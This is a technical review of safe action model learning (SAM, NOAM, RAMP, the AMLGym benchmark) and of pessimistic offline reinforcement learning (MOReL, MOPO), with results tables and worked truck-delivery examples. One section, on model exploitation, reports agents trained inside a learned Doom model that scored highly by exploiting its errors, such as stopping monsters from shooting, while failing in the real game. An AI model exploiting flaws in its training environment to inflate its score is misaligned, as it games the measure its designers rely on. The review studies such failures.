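Aineto and Scala tested VSLAM on Blocks, Driverlog, Miconic and Satellite. They solved 20 random problems in each domain and used the solution steps as successes. For failures, they randomly picked actions that were impossible in the states along the way. In the original domains, no new kinds of successful transition appeared after the second problem, and all the learners performed the same. Aineto and Scala therefore added extra parameters to the actions, which gave the learners more literals to consider and produced 10 to 30 times as many distinct successes.

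They measured the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's allowed transitions that are valid, and recall is the share of valid transitions that the model allows. A safe model always has perfect precision, and a complete model always has perfect recall.

The complete model generally scored better early on, and the safe model overtook it as data accumulated. The safe model did comparatively well in Blocks, and the complete model in Miconic and Satellite. Aineto and Scala attribute this difference between domains to how strict the real preconditions are. They collected 882 failures and 66 successes in Blocks, compared with 166 failures and 64 successes in Satellite.

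This ratio also affects the score directly, because the test data came from the same collection. A model that allowed every action in every state would score about 0.13 in Blocks and 0.43 in Satellite without learning anything, so part of the complete model's early lead comes from the mix of test cases. The F1 score gives equal weight to forbidding an action that would have worked and allowing one that fails. The experiment did not measure how many problems a planner could solve with either model.

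The published version includes results for FAMA, which returns an arbitrary consistent model. FAMA did best in Blocks, where its ban on negative preconditions soon left only the true model. In Miconic its score rose and fell as demonstrations were added, while both of VSLAM's models improved steadily. FAMA ran out of memory in the other two domains.

### How NOAM works

VSLAM learns from demonstrations that someone else has collected. The Numeric Online Action Model learner (NOAM), which Mordoch and colleagues presented in 2026, collects its own, in domains with numbers as well as true-or-false facts. In each episode, it receives a new problem and proceeds as follows:

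1. It looks for a plan with the safe model, which it learns with N-SAM*. If it finds one, the agent executes it and the episode ends.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a plan with the optimistic model. If there is one, the agent executes it until it reaches the goal or an action fails.
3. If there is no plan, or if the plan fails, the agent explores.

To learn the optimistic model from failures, NOAM must work out whether each one was caused by a true-or-false precondition or a numeric one. For example, a truck may fail to leave because the gate is closed or because it has too little fuel. NOAM checks the state in which the action failed against the safe model. If the state met all the safe model's true-or-false preconditions, a numeric precondition must have failed, because the real true-or-false preconditions are among those the safe model requires. If the state met all the safe model's numeric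 preconditions, a true-or-false precondition must have failed. If the state violated some of each, NOAM sets the failure aside until the safe model is precise enough to classify it.

For true-or-false facts, each failure yields a clause listing its possible causes, such as "the gate must be open or the truck must be loaded". Together, these clauses express the same condition as VSLAM's alternative preconditions, but they can be much shorter. For example, if ten failures each have two possible causes and share none, there are ten clauses but 1,024 alternatives.

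NOAM learns numeric preconditions with support vector machines, a standard method for separating two groups of points by the widest possible margin. It takes the failure closest to the successes, computes a boundary between that failure and the successes, and discards every failure on the other side of the boundary from the successes. It repeats this until no failures remain, and the boundaries become the preconditions.

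In the earlier fuel example, an empty truck had left successfully with 20, 35 and 60 litres. If it then fails to leave with 5 litres, the optimistic model sets the minimum halfway between 5 and 20, at 12.5 litres, although the true minimum is 10. The safe model still allows only 20 to 60 litres, because failures do not enlarge the convex hull.

NOAM's optimistic model is not complete, since in the example it forbids leaving with 11 litres, which would work. Its effects are also incomplete, because it predicts a single outcome that includes every true-or-false effect the data have not excluded, whereas VSLAM's complete model allows for each possible combination. A plan may therefore still exist even if the planner finds none with NOAM's optimistic model.

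During exploration, NOAM gives priority to actions whose success is uncertain. It avoids an action if the safe model already allows it, if a clause rules it out, or if adding the current state to the successes would produce a hull that contains a known failure. For example, if leaving with 20 litres succeeded and leaving with 5 failed, leaving with 3 cannot work, because any range that includes 3 and 20 also includes 5. Leaving with 15 litres or with 70 would be informative.

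### Why an optimistic plan suspends safety

NOAM's safe model remains safe throughout, but the agent's behaviour is not safe when it follows an optimistic plan. An action in the plan may be impossible, or it may lead to a state that the model did not predict, in which case every later step rests on a wrong prediction. Mordoch and colleagues consider this risk unavoidable, because an agent that never executes a doubtful action learns nothing beyond what its safe model already contains.

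They limit the consequences of failure by assuming that the agent notices every failure and that a failed action leaves the state unchanged. A truck with too little fuel therefore stays in the depot instead of stopping halfway to the next town. Mehta and colleagues similarly assume that their exploring agent can always return to the states it has left. Stern and Juba's nano-bots could rely on neither assumption. Even where failed actions are harmless, an action that succeeds with an unexpected effect may use up something the agent needs.

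One way to limit the risk is to run NOAM in a trial environment and then deploy only the safe model. The safe model's guarantee holds in deployment only if actions work the same way there as in the trial environment. Whether to execute optimistic plans after deployment depends on how bad a failure would be compared with a refusal.

### NOAM on nine domains

Mordoch and colleagues ran NOAM for 80 episodes in each of nine domains, with 20 further problems for testing. Two of the domains, Pogo and Sword, are crafting tasks from Minecraft. When no plan succeeded in an episode, the agent explored until it had completed 100 successful steps or failed 50,000 times. The table shows how the two models performed afterwards.

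| Domain | Safe: valid uses allowed | Optimistic: valid uses allowed | Safe: problems solved | Optimistic: problems solved | Optimistic: plans that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 79% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 3% |
| Depots | 24% | 99% | 71% | 94% | 1% |
| Driverlog | 52% | 100% | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Farmland | 41% | 83% | 95% | 91% | 5% |
| Pogo | 36% | 93% | 81% | 24% | 76% |
| Rovers | 68% | 99% | 50% | 88% | 0% |
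| Sailing | 73% | 95% | 71% | 63% | 17% |
| Satellite | 7% | 97% | 24% | 71% | 2% |
| Sword | 22% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 7% |

The last column gives failed plans as a share of all test problems. The optimistic model allowed far more valid uses of actions than the safe model in almost every domain, but it solved more problems in only four. In Pogo, nearly every action it allowed in the test data was valid (its precision rounds to 100%), yet 76% of the problems led to a plan that could not be executed. A few wrongly permitted actions can make many plans fail if they give the planner a shortcut.

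More data should make the optimistic model more precise, but Mordoch and colleagues do not say how many observations would be enough. A fuel level can take infinitely many values, so there may always be an untested value just above the last one that failed. Mordoch and colleagues also do not report how many actions failed during training, the number that Walsh and Littman's approach would limit.

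The researchers also tested simpler versions of NOAM, measuring the share of problems solved during training. In Pogo, a version with only the safe model and random exploration solved 3%. Adding the optimistic model raised this to 24%, and choosing informative actions raised it to 75%.

However, the agent solved more problems without the safe model in Rovers (66% instead of 56%) and Satellite (44% instead of 40%). Mordoch and colleagues traced this to problems that both versions could solve. Every action in a safe plan is already certain to work, so executing the plan adds nothing to the models. An optimistic plan for the same problem can fail, but it can also provide new information. Trying the safe model first therefore avoids failures in the current episode but slows learning.

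### RAMP: exploring with reinforcement learning

*RAMP* (Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues, 2026) replaces the optimistic model with a neural network policy. The agent plans only with the safe model from N-SAM*, so every plan it executes is safe. When the planner finds no plan, the policy chooses the actions, and these can fail. As in NOAM, a failed action leaves the state unchanged. The policy is trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Each episode provides data for both the safe model and the policy.

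The policy also trains on the planner's solutions. PPO learns little from actions that have low probability under the current policy, and the planner's choices often do. To avoid this problem, Benyamin and colleagues mask every action except the planner's choice. With the usual form of masking, though, the only unmasked action has probability 1 whatever the network's parameters are, so the policy would not learn from that step which action to choose. The experiments compare RAMP only with PPO alone, so they do not show whether training on the planner's solutions improves the policy.

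The comparison covered small and large problems in Counters, Sailing, Depots and Pogo. RAMP solved more problems than PPO in almost every case and usually found shorter solutions. PPO solved none of the large Depots problems, while RAMP's planner found a plan in about 93% of the episodes. These results are for the training problems, which were drawn repeatedly from a set of 50 with the same goal.

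A very restrictive model was enough for the narrow task of solving small Depots problems. Benyamin and colleagues report that an average of 4.2 trajectories sufficed to learn a model that could solve the later problems. The final model allowed only 13% of the valid uses of actions in the test data. Once the planner could solve every problem it received, the agent stopped exploring, and its safe plans added nothing to the model.

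In the large Pogo problems, the model allowed 73% of the valid uses, but the planner reached its 60-second limit in about 282 of 300 episodes. The agent had to rely on its policy in nearly all of them, and RAMP did no better than PPO.

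## Conservative and unconstrained learners on the same benchmarks

Two studies tested SAM on the same planning domains as learners that do not guarantee safety. Juba and colleagues compared SAM with FAMA in 2021, and Stern and colleagues compared SAM with three newer learners in 2025.

### SAM against FAMA

Juba and colleagues tested both learners on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition. They solved generated problems with a planner that had the true model, and gave each learner the resulting transitions one at a time until its model was equivalent to the true one. Both learners succeeded in every domain. The table shows what each learner needed on the largest problems.

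| Domain | SAM: traces | FAMA: traces | SAM: transitions | FAMA: transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 1 | 2 | 42 | 72 |
| Depot | 1 | 1 | 28 | 36 |
| Ferry | 1 | 1 | 14 | 17 |
| Floortile (5x4) | 1 | 2 | 16 | 52 |
| Gripper | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Hanoi | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Npuzzle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parking | 2 | 3 | 72 | 98 |
| Satellite | 1 | 1 | 26 | 34 |
| Sokoban | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Spanner | 1 | 1 | 20 | 22 |
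| Transport | 1 | 1 | 24 | 30 |

SAM needed fewer transitions than FAMA in ten domains and the same number in two. SAM is also faster in principle, because its running time grows linearly with the number of transitions, while FAMA has to solve a planning problem that can take exponential time.

The stopping rule limits what we can conclude from these numbers. Only the experimenters knew the true model, so only they could tell when a learner had found it. SAM's model stays correct from then on, but Juba and colleagues point out that FAMA may later add irrelevant literals or remove correct ones. The count also doesn't measure how the models performed before the match, when a planner using SAM's model might have found no plan for solvable problems and one using FAMA's might have produced plans that fail.

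The comparison that counted learned models as "equivalent" to the true model must have disregarded some surplus preconditions. In Npuzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, SAM needed one transition to learn an equivalent model. After one transition, the learned model still requires everything that was true of the tile and the two squares beforehand, including that the tile was not already on its destination square, which the true model does not require.

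Juba and colleagues chose only domains in which injective binding holds, and no action in these domains has more than five parameters. Both properties make learning easier for SAM.

### Four learners on twenty domains

Stern and colleagues reviewed how researchers had evaluated nine model learners, and found that the evaluations of only two had measured how often plans fail. They therefore built AMLGym, a public framework for comparing learners, and used it to test four of them:

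- **SAM** keeps every literal that held before each use of an action.
- **OffLAM** can fill gaps in traces, and it assumes that preconditions are never negative.
- **NOLAM** uses probabilities to learn from traces with wrong values.
- **ROSAME** uses deep learning to estimate how likely each literal is to be a precondition or effect.

All four received complete, error-free traces. According to AMLGym's *Passive Algorithms*, only SAM was designed for this setting.

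The benchmark has 20 competition domains with ten training traces each. A planner with the true model produced the traces, but at each step the agent took a random action with probability 0.2 and then replanned. The planner looked for optimal plans in 30% of the problems and used a faster, greedy search in the rest, which gives the learners more variety. In Barman, for example, an agent can clean a used shot glass and then fill it, or refill it in one step. An optimal plan always takes the shorter route, so optimal plans alone could leave out the longer one. The experimenters also made sure that every lifted action occurred at least once, which removes one of the two reasons a safe model may fail to solve a problem.

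AMLGym measures a model in three ways:

1. **Syntactic similarity** compares the model's literals with those of a reference model. Precision is the share of learned literals that are in the reference, and recall is the share of reference literals that the learner found.
2. **Predictive power** uses states from 100 new traces. For applicability, the scores are again precision (how many allowed uses work) and recall (how many working uses the model allows). Similar scores compare the predicted changes with the real ones.
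3. **Problem solving** counts the test problems for which the planner finds a plan that works, and those for which its plan fails. There are at most ten problems per domain, with a limit of 60 seconds each.

The next table averages the published results over the 20 domains.

| Measure | SAM | OffLAM | NOLAM | ROSAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions: syntactic precision | 61% | 92% | 54% | 85% |
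| Preconditions: syntactic recall | 98% | 99% | 98% | 91% |
| Applicability: precision | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 94% |
| Applicability: recall | 89% | 99% | 89% | 90% |
| Problems solved | 80% | 90% | 75% | 54% |
| Problems with a plan that fails | 0% | 10% | 5% | 17% |

For predicted effects, SAM, OffLAM and NOLAM had perfect scores in every domain, and ROSAME averaged 97% precision and 95% recall. This measure is lenient because it counts only states where both the model and the environment allow the action, so an action with wrong effects is never penalized if its learned preconditions contradict each other.

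In eleven domains, the planner solved every problem with the models from SAM, OffLAM and NOLAM. The other nine account for all the differences between these three learners in problems solved:

| Domain | Most parameters | SAM: valid uses allowed | SAM: solved | OffLAM: solved | NOLAM: solved | ROSAME: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 6 | 92% | 80% | 100% | 80% | 4% |
| Childsnack | 4 | 86% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
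| Elevators | 5 | 87% | 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Floortile | 4 | 93% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 2% |
| Goldminer | 2 | 98% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nomystery | 6 | 67% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Parking | 3 | 89% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 18% |
| Rovers | 6 | 75% | 20% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| TPP | 7 | 27% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The planner found a plan for every problem with OffLAM's models, but all the plans in Childsnack and Goldminer failed. With SAM's models, it found no plan for about a fifth of the problems, but none of the plans it did find failed. If a solved problem scores 1, a problem without a plan scores 0, and a failed plan scores −*c*, OffLAM averages 0.9 − 0.1*c* per problem and SAM averages 0.795. SAM therefore does better when *c* is greater than 1.05. A user with a single domain cannot rely on this average, because OffLAM's model solved either all of a domain's problems or none.

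SAM led in Childsnack mainly because the other three programs could not represent named objects, rather than because of its caution. ROSAME was built for noisy data and the experimenters did not tune its settings, which may partly explain its low scores.

Stern and colleagues attribute the absence of failed plans to SAM's safety guarantee, but that guarantee covers only the 16 domains with injective binding. It does not cover Childsnack, Goldminer, Rovers or TPP, the only domains in which SAM's models lacked some reference preconditions. No plan failed in these four domains either, but the guarantee does not explain why. In TPP, the planner solved no problems, so the absence of failed plans there is little evidence of safety.

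### Why the measures disagree

The truck domain has five preconditions, one for *move* and two each for *load* and *unload*. The table compares three faulty models of the domain, with syntactic scores averaged over the three actions.

| Learned model | Precision | Recall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM's model from trace 3, with one harmless surplus precondition per action | 61% | 100% | Every delivery succeeds |
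| The true model without the condition that the truck must be at the loading place | 100% | 83% | The shortest plan fails whenever the package is waiting in another town |
| The true model plus the condition that a truck must be refrigerated for loading, in a depot without refrigerated trucks | 89% | 100% | No waiting package can be delivered |

The only useful model is the one with the lowest precision. If the truck and the package start in random towns, the missing precondition makes two thirds of the shortest plans fail. In a domain with dozens of preconditions, the same omission would hardly change the syntactic score.

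Predicted applicability detects both serious faults. Over the twelve physically possible states, only a third of the loads allowed by the model that omits the truck's location would work, and the model that requires refrigeration allows no loads. But this measure can also miss errors. On Goldminer, OffLAM's model scored 100% for both applicability and effects, yet every plan failed. The model lacked an effect that makes a fact false. In the training traces, that fact was always false before the action, so no learner could observe the change. The planner therefore relied on the fact staying true to satisfy a later action's precondition.

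SAM did not observe the effect either, but it kept the precondition that the fact be false, so the missing effect was harmless. In Goldminer, this precondition determined whether a learner solved every problem or none.

As with N-SAM, the share of valid uses that a model allows is a poor predictor of how many problems the planner can solve with it. SAM's model allowed 77% of valid uses in Satellite, where the planner solved every problem, and 87% in Elevators, where it solved one problem in ten.

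### How OffLAM avoids most refusals

Stern and colleagues attribute most of the problems that SAM left unsolved to unnecessary negative preconditions. None of the 20 domains needs negative preconditions, so OffLAM was correct to assume there were none, but SAM did not have this information.

Even if SAM knew that actions never require a fact to be false, it could not safely drop all its negative preconditions. Suppose a fact was false before and after every recorded use of an action. The action might still make that fact false when it starts out true, as in Goldminer, and the records would not show this. SAM would also need to know that actions never delete a fact they do not require. Under injective binding, these two pieces of knowledge together would make every remaining negative precondition unnecessary. The second holds in 17 of the 20 domains, all except Goldminer, Satellite and a version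 of Blocksworld called Matching-BW. Much of OffLAM's advantage therefore comes from an assumption that suits these benchmarks, and a safe learner could use the same knowledge if an engineer could vouch for it.

The negative preconditions may also explain a conflict with the 2021 study, which may have left them out. In that study, one trace of Satellite was enough for SAM, but in 2025 its model still ruled out 23% of valid action uses after ten traces.

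### Later results

AMLGym has grown since the first evaluation, and its documentation, AMLGym (2025), now lists three learners that choose their own actions, including OLAM. AMLGym's *Tutorial AAMAS 2026* (2026) describes SAM as powerful for fully observed traces, OffLAM for partially observed ones and NOLAM for noisy ones. Yet OffLAM solved more problems than SAM in 2025 even though the traces were fully observed, so the argument for SAM is that it avoids failed plans.

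Jewett and colleagues adapted AMLGym's data procedure and measures to test OHCAM, and their scores disagreed in similar ways. In Miconic, the learner Cluster&Intersect underestimated how many passengers would board the lift, but its plans solved every problem because the lift could visit a floor again. In CityCar, the planner solved some tasks with OHCAM's short preconditions but ran out of time with a safe, more restrictive version of the same model.

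Scores from different studies are hard to compare even when the metrics have the same name. If a model never allows an action, AMLGym gives it a precision of 100% and a recall of 0% for that action. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) sets precision to zero if a learned model produces no next state. A model that forbids every action would therefore have 100% precision in AMLGym but zero in the 2026 paper.

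The ranking of learners can also depend on the data. In the visual domains that Kikaj and colleagues used, ROSAME-I, which learns from images, did better than NeSyAM when the images were complete but worse when random parts were hidden.

### How the benchmarks favour SAM

SAM does better when actions have few parameters, because they have fewer candidate preconditions. The AMLGym results fit this pattern. In the 13 domains whose actions have at most four parameters, the planner solved at least 90% of the problems with SAM's models. In four of the seven domains that have actions with more parameters, it solved at most 20%. Aineto and Scala found that many standard domains are also so simple that a few traces cover nearly everything.

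The traces were also unusually helpful. A planner with the true model produced them, and the random actions ruled out coincidental facts that SAM would otherwise have kept as preconditions. Traces from a working warehouse would rarely include random actions. As in the N-SAM experiments, the kind of planner that produced most of the traces also solved the test problems.

Every learner received the correct names and arguments of all actions and fluents. Stern and colleagues left out learners that invent their own state description from action sequences, because it is unclear how to apply their models to states described in another vocabulary. In a real application, people or perception software would have to provide the state description. The evaluation does not test what happens if that description lacks a relevant fact, or if the traces contain gaps or wrong values, which the other three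 learners were designed to handle.

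## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning: MOReL and MOPO

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to behave from a fixed dataset, without experimenting. Juba compares this with safe action model learning because both rely on trajectories that another agent provided instead of exploring blindly. Juba's examples include MOReL and MOPO, two methods from 2020 that are pessimistic about whatever the data leave uncertain. Both measure uncertainty statistically, whereas SAM uses logic to derive what is certain, so their guarantees differ from SAM's.

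The datasets consist of transitions, each with a numerical reward. The agent seeks a policy with a high value, which is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards the policy earns. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the agent in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps ahead.

A model-based method first trains a model, usually a neural network, to predict the next state from the current state and the action. It then optimizes a policy on simulated experience from this model. The simulation can include behaviour that nobody recorded, which is the main attraction of the approach. But the method collects no new experience that could correct the model's errors.

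### Model exploitation

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, standard normal error. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 100 exceeds the true value by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, because the planner selects the plan whose value the model overestimates most. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. The effect grows with the number of plans, reaching almost five standard deviations for a million.

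The problem is worse when errors vary in size, as real ones do. Suppose the data cover 90 of the 100 plans well, so that their errors are only a tenth as large as those of the other ten. On average, the best-looking of the 90 is then overrated by about 0.25, and the best-looking of the ten by about 1.5. The planner will choose one of the ten poorly covered plans about 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term model exploitation for a policy doing well in a learned model only because the model is wrong. The planner in the truck example did the same thing when it found a shortcut through a missing precondition.

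Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) give a well-known example in *World Models*. They trained a model of a scene from the video game Doom on 10,000 rounds of random play, then trained an agent entirely inside the model. The agent had to dodge fireballs, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, it learned two tricks that don't work in the real game. In some rounds it moved in a way that kept the model's monsters from ever shooting, and in others it made fireballs vanish as they formed.

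Ha and Schmidhuber made exploitation harder by adding randomness to the model's predictions, which they controlled with a "temperature" setting:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that acted at random scored 210 in the real game, so the agents with the best scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the agents hardly had to exploit the model, because its monsters failed to shoot no matter what the agents did. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature only by testing the agents in the real game, which an offline learner cannot do.

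### Why better models do not remove the problem

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a learned model as exploitable if it ranks some policy above one that is better in reality. The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable if the agent can freely vary its action probabilities. Apart from trivial cases in which all policies are equally good, a model is unexploitable only if it ranks every pair of policies correctly. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not help.

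Small errors in the ranking may be tolerable, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any set of next states. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest tolerable misjudgement, in the sense that the model and reality must never disagree about two policies by more than ε each. This holds if 1/(1 − γ) is at most

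H = ½ · (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))

For ε = 1 and a model that is off by at most 1% per step, H is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends H only to 101 steps, so planning about ten times further ahead requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

The definition includes both good policies that the model underrates and bad ones that it overrates, so pessimistic models can also get rankings wrong. Planning with a pessimistic model may miss the best policy because it involves something unfamiliar, but is much less likely to select a bad policy because of an error in that policy's favour.

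Another approach is to repair the model. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose asking people which of two simulated sequences looks more physically realistic. People can judge this without knowing the task, for example by noticing that an agent has walked through a wall. The method selects sequences for which the model's predictions are uncertain. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. However, a program with access to the real dynamics made the comparisons instead of people, and the experiments did not measure whether agents still exploited errors in the model.

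### MOReL: stopping at the edge of the known

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, keep the agent away from places where the model might be wrong. Their method has four steps:

1. Train several neural networks on the same data to predict the next state. The networks start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order. The experiments used four.
2. For each combination of a state and an action, measure the largest distance between any two of the networks' predictions. Label the combination "unknown" if this distance exceeds a threshold, and "known" otherwise.
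3. Build a pessimistic model. Known combinations lead to the predicted next state. Unknown ones lead to an additional state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step.
4. Optimize a policy in the pessimistic model.

The theory assumes an ideal detector in step 2, which labels a combination as known only if it can guarantee that the model's error there is at most α. Let R be the largest possible reward or penalty per step, and let HALT cost R per step. If the initial states are modelled correctly, every policy satisfies

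real value ≥ value in the pessimistic model − 2γRα/(1 − γ)²

With R = 1, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the last term is 1.8, and values range from −10 to 10. With γ = 0.99, the last term is 198 and values range from −100 to 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Reducing the term to 10 would require an α of about 0.0005.

A second bound concerns how much the agent loses through its caution. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimization, the learned policy may fall short of the best one by up to

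2R/(1 − γ) · E[γᵀ]

where T is the number of steps before the best policy first does something unknown. If it never does, the loss is zero. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 73 if this happens after 100 steps and about 1.3 if it happens after 500. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can do much better, because the data do not show what lies beyond the point where the best policy leaves them.

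MOReL had the best average result in 12 of 20 test cases, which covered four simulated robots with five datasets each. Without the pessimistic step, performance on three of the four robots often collapsed after a few hundred rounds of policy optimization. With MOReL it remained stable, and a policy's value in the pessimistic model never greatly exceeded its real value. These results do not follow from the theorem, because the tests replaced the ideal detector with a hand-set threshold on the networks' disagreement.

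### MOPO: charging for uncertainty

MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed at the same time, lets the agent enter uncertain territory at a price. It replaces the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model may be about action *a* in state *s*, and λ sets the price of uncertainty. In the example with 100 plans, deducting twice each plan's standard error would make the planner choose one of the 90 well-understood plans about four times out of five.

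The guarantee rests on a bound on how much the model's errors can change a policy's value. A wrong prediction affects the value only to the extent that the predicted next state is worth more or less than the real one. This difference is at most the model's error multiplied by a constant that depends on how large values can get. So if u is never smaller than the model's error, a large enough λ makes the penalized value of every policy a lower bound on its real value.

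It follows that the policy π̂ that MOPO selects satisfies

V(π̂) ≥ V(π) − 2λ · U(π)  for every policy π

Here V is a policy's value in the real environment, and U(π) is the expected discounted sum of u when the agent follows π in the model. The factor 2 arises because the model's estimate of π's value may be too low by up to λU(π), and the penalty subtracts another λU(π). MOPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is reliable, including, roughly, the one that produced the data.

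The theory prescribes a large penalty. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, λ is 99, so an estimated error of 1% cancels nearly all of the maximum reward for a step. In practice, the user chooses λ, and the error estimate u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for its own output. Yu and colleagues write that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". The estimator also includes randomness in the environment itself, so MOPO can penalize an action even when the model predicts the probabilities of its outcomes exactly.

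According to Yu and colleagues, an advantage of MOPO over MOReL is that the agent can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. If a truck could save ten points by crossing a bridge that appears in no log, and the penalty for crossing were four, MOPO would send it across, whereas MOReL would treat the crossing as the end of the journey. The penalty would be too low if the bridge were closed, but the dataset doesn't show whether it is. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports an experiment with a similar penalty for agents that learn from images, and concludes that it was "insufficient for safety", especially in the harder version of the task. Without the penalty, the agent did nothing meaningful.

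### Current results

Researchers often compare these methods on simulated walking and running robots from the D4RL benchmark, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. In 2020, Kidambi and colleagues reported average scores of 64 for MOReL and 37 for MOPO over twelve datasets. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 70 for MOPO and 84 for the best method in its comparison, a conservative one called VIPO. MOPO's higher score probably comes from later tuning and revised datasets, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

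Ni and colleagues question whether pessimism is necessary. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 networks, which are used to find a policy that does well on average across them, with no penalty for uncertainty. It scores 80. They illustrate the idea with two slot machines, only one of which appears in the data, where it pays out half the time. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, an agent always plays that machine. NEUBAY's agent briefly tries the other one and stays with it if it pays better. This is sensible if a bad trial does little harm, but Stern and Juba's nano-bots could not risk one.

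The right penalty varies a lot between tasks. When Ni and colleagues added one to NEUBAY, a small penalty left the average score for the walking and running robots at about 80, while a very large one reduced it to 57. But on one dataset for these robots, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. In four tasks where a robot must find its way through a maze, even the smallest penalty cut the average score from 43 to 5.

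Ni and colleagues chose their settings for each dataset by testing the resulting policies in the real environment, here a simulator. They note that this is common practice and that researchers evaluated the competing methods the same way. The published scores therefore show what a method can achieve when someone can test many policies and keep the best. Offline learning is supposed to avoid such testing, and a user without a simulator has to guess the penalty.

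High scores are also weak evidence that penalties work by preventing model exploitation. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics. MOPO then failed in most environments, even though a perfect model should have been ideal. Other methods with such penalties would fail in the same way, because all the penalties are zero when the model is perfect.

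They traced this to the length of the simulations. To limit errors, these methods simulate only a few steps from each recorded state. The learner estimates the value of a state from its estimate for the next one, but some states can occur only at the end of a simulation, so their values are used without ever being corrected. The policy learns to reach those states whose values happen to be too high, and estimated values then explode even though the simulated rewards remain normal. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mainly been suppressing this problem. The results for NEUBAY fit their explanation, since versions with short simulations often failed because of severe overestimation, while versions with simulations of several hundred steps worked.

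### Pessimism in SAM and in offline reinforcement learning

In MOReL's terms, SAM compares every model consistent with the data instead of four networks, and its permitted error α is zero. Kidambi and colleagues note that their detector may label a state-action pair as unknown even when the model is right about it. SAM's surplus preconditions have the same effect.

| | MOReL | MOPO | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
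| Treatment of doubtful actions | The simulated episode ends with a penalty | The reward falls as uncertainty rises | The model forbids the action |
| Guarantee | The real value is at most a fixed amount below the predicted one | The real value is at least the penalized one | The real states are exactly the predicted ones |
| Main assumption | The detector recognizes every large error | The uncertainty estimate is never too low | The true model has the assumed logical form, and the traces are correct |
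| Little is lost if | The best policy stays among known actions | A good policy meets little uncertainty | New problems resemble the training problems |

MOReL's exclusion is less strict than SAM's, because an agent may accept a small chance of ending up in HALT if the alternatives are poor enough. MOReL and MOPO also return a policy for every task, however low its guaranteed value, so the user has to decide when a policy is too risky to run. With SAM's model, the planner reports failure when it finds no plan.

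A lower bound on value also gives less information about what will happen than a prediction of each state does. A value of 90 can mean that every run earns 90, or that nine runs out of ten earn 100 and the tenth earns nothing. With SAM's model, the planner can reject plans that would break a safety rule. In MOReL or MOPO, the designer would have to express such a rule as a penalty in the reward, and the guarantee would still apply only to the average. SAM+, which handles random outcomes, is closer to MOReL and MOPO because it too can only bound a policy's chance of success.

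Both kinds of guarantee can fail without warning. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists as a limitation that estimated uncertainty may not match the true dynamics outside the data. SAM goes wrong if the states lack a relevant fact, as in the example of the closed road, and Juba writes that "the guarantees are only as good as the assumptions". But SAM's assumptions are easier to check because they are about the domain. An engineer who knows the depot can judge whether driving depends only on recorded properties of the truck and the two places, whereas hardly anyone could judge whether four networks will disagree wherever they are wrong.

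The approaches also use different baselines to measure how much caution reduces performance. MOReL's bound compares the learned policy with the optimal one, and is useful only if the data cover most of what the optimal policy does. Approximate completeness compares the planner with whoever produced the traces, so it needs no separate assumption about coverage. MOReL has a similar result, which shows that its policy eventually does at least about as well as the behaviour in the data.

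### Where the analogy fails

The truck example shows how much SAM gains from its symbolic structure. The twelve physically possible states give 30 valid state-action pairs: 24 moves, three loads and three unloads. The three short traces contain eight of them. A learner that treats each pair separately can guarantee only those eight. The grounded conservative learner can guarantee 11, because it uses the fact that preconditions are conjunctions. SAM can guarantee all 30, because it also uses the fact that the same rules apply to all places. In a depot with a hundred places there are about a million pairs, and SAM's model is safe for all of them without any further traces.

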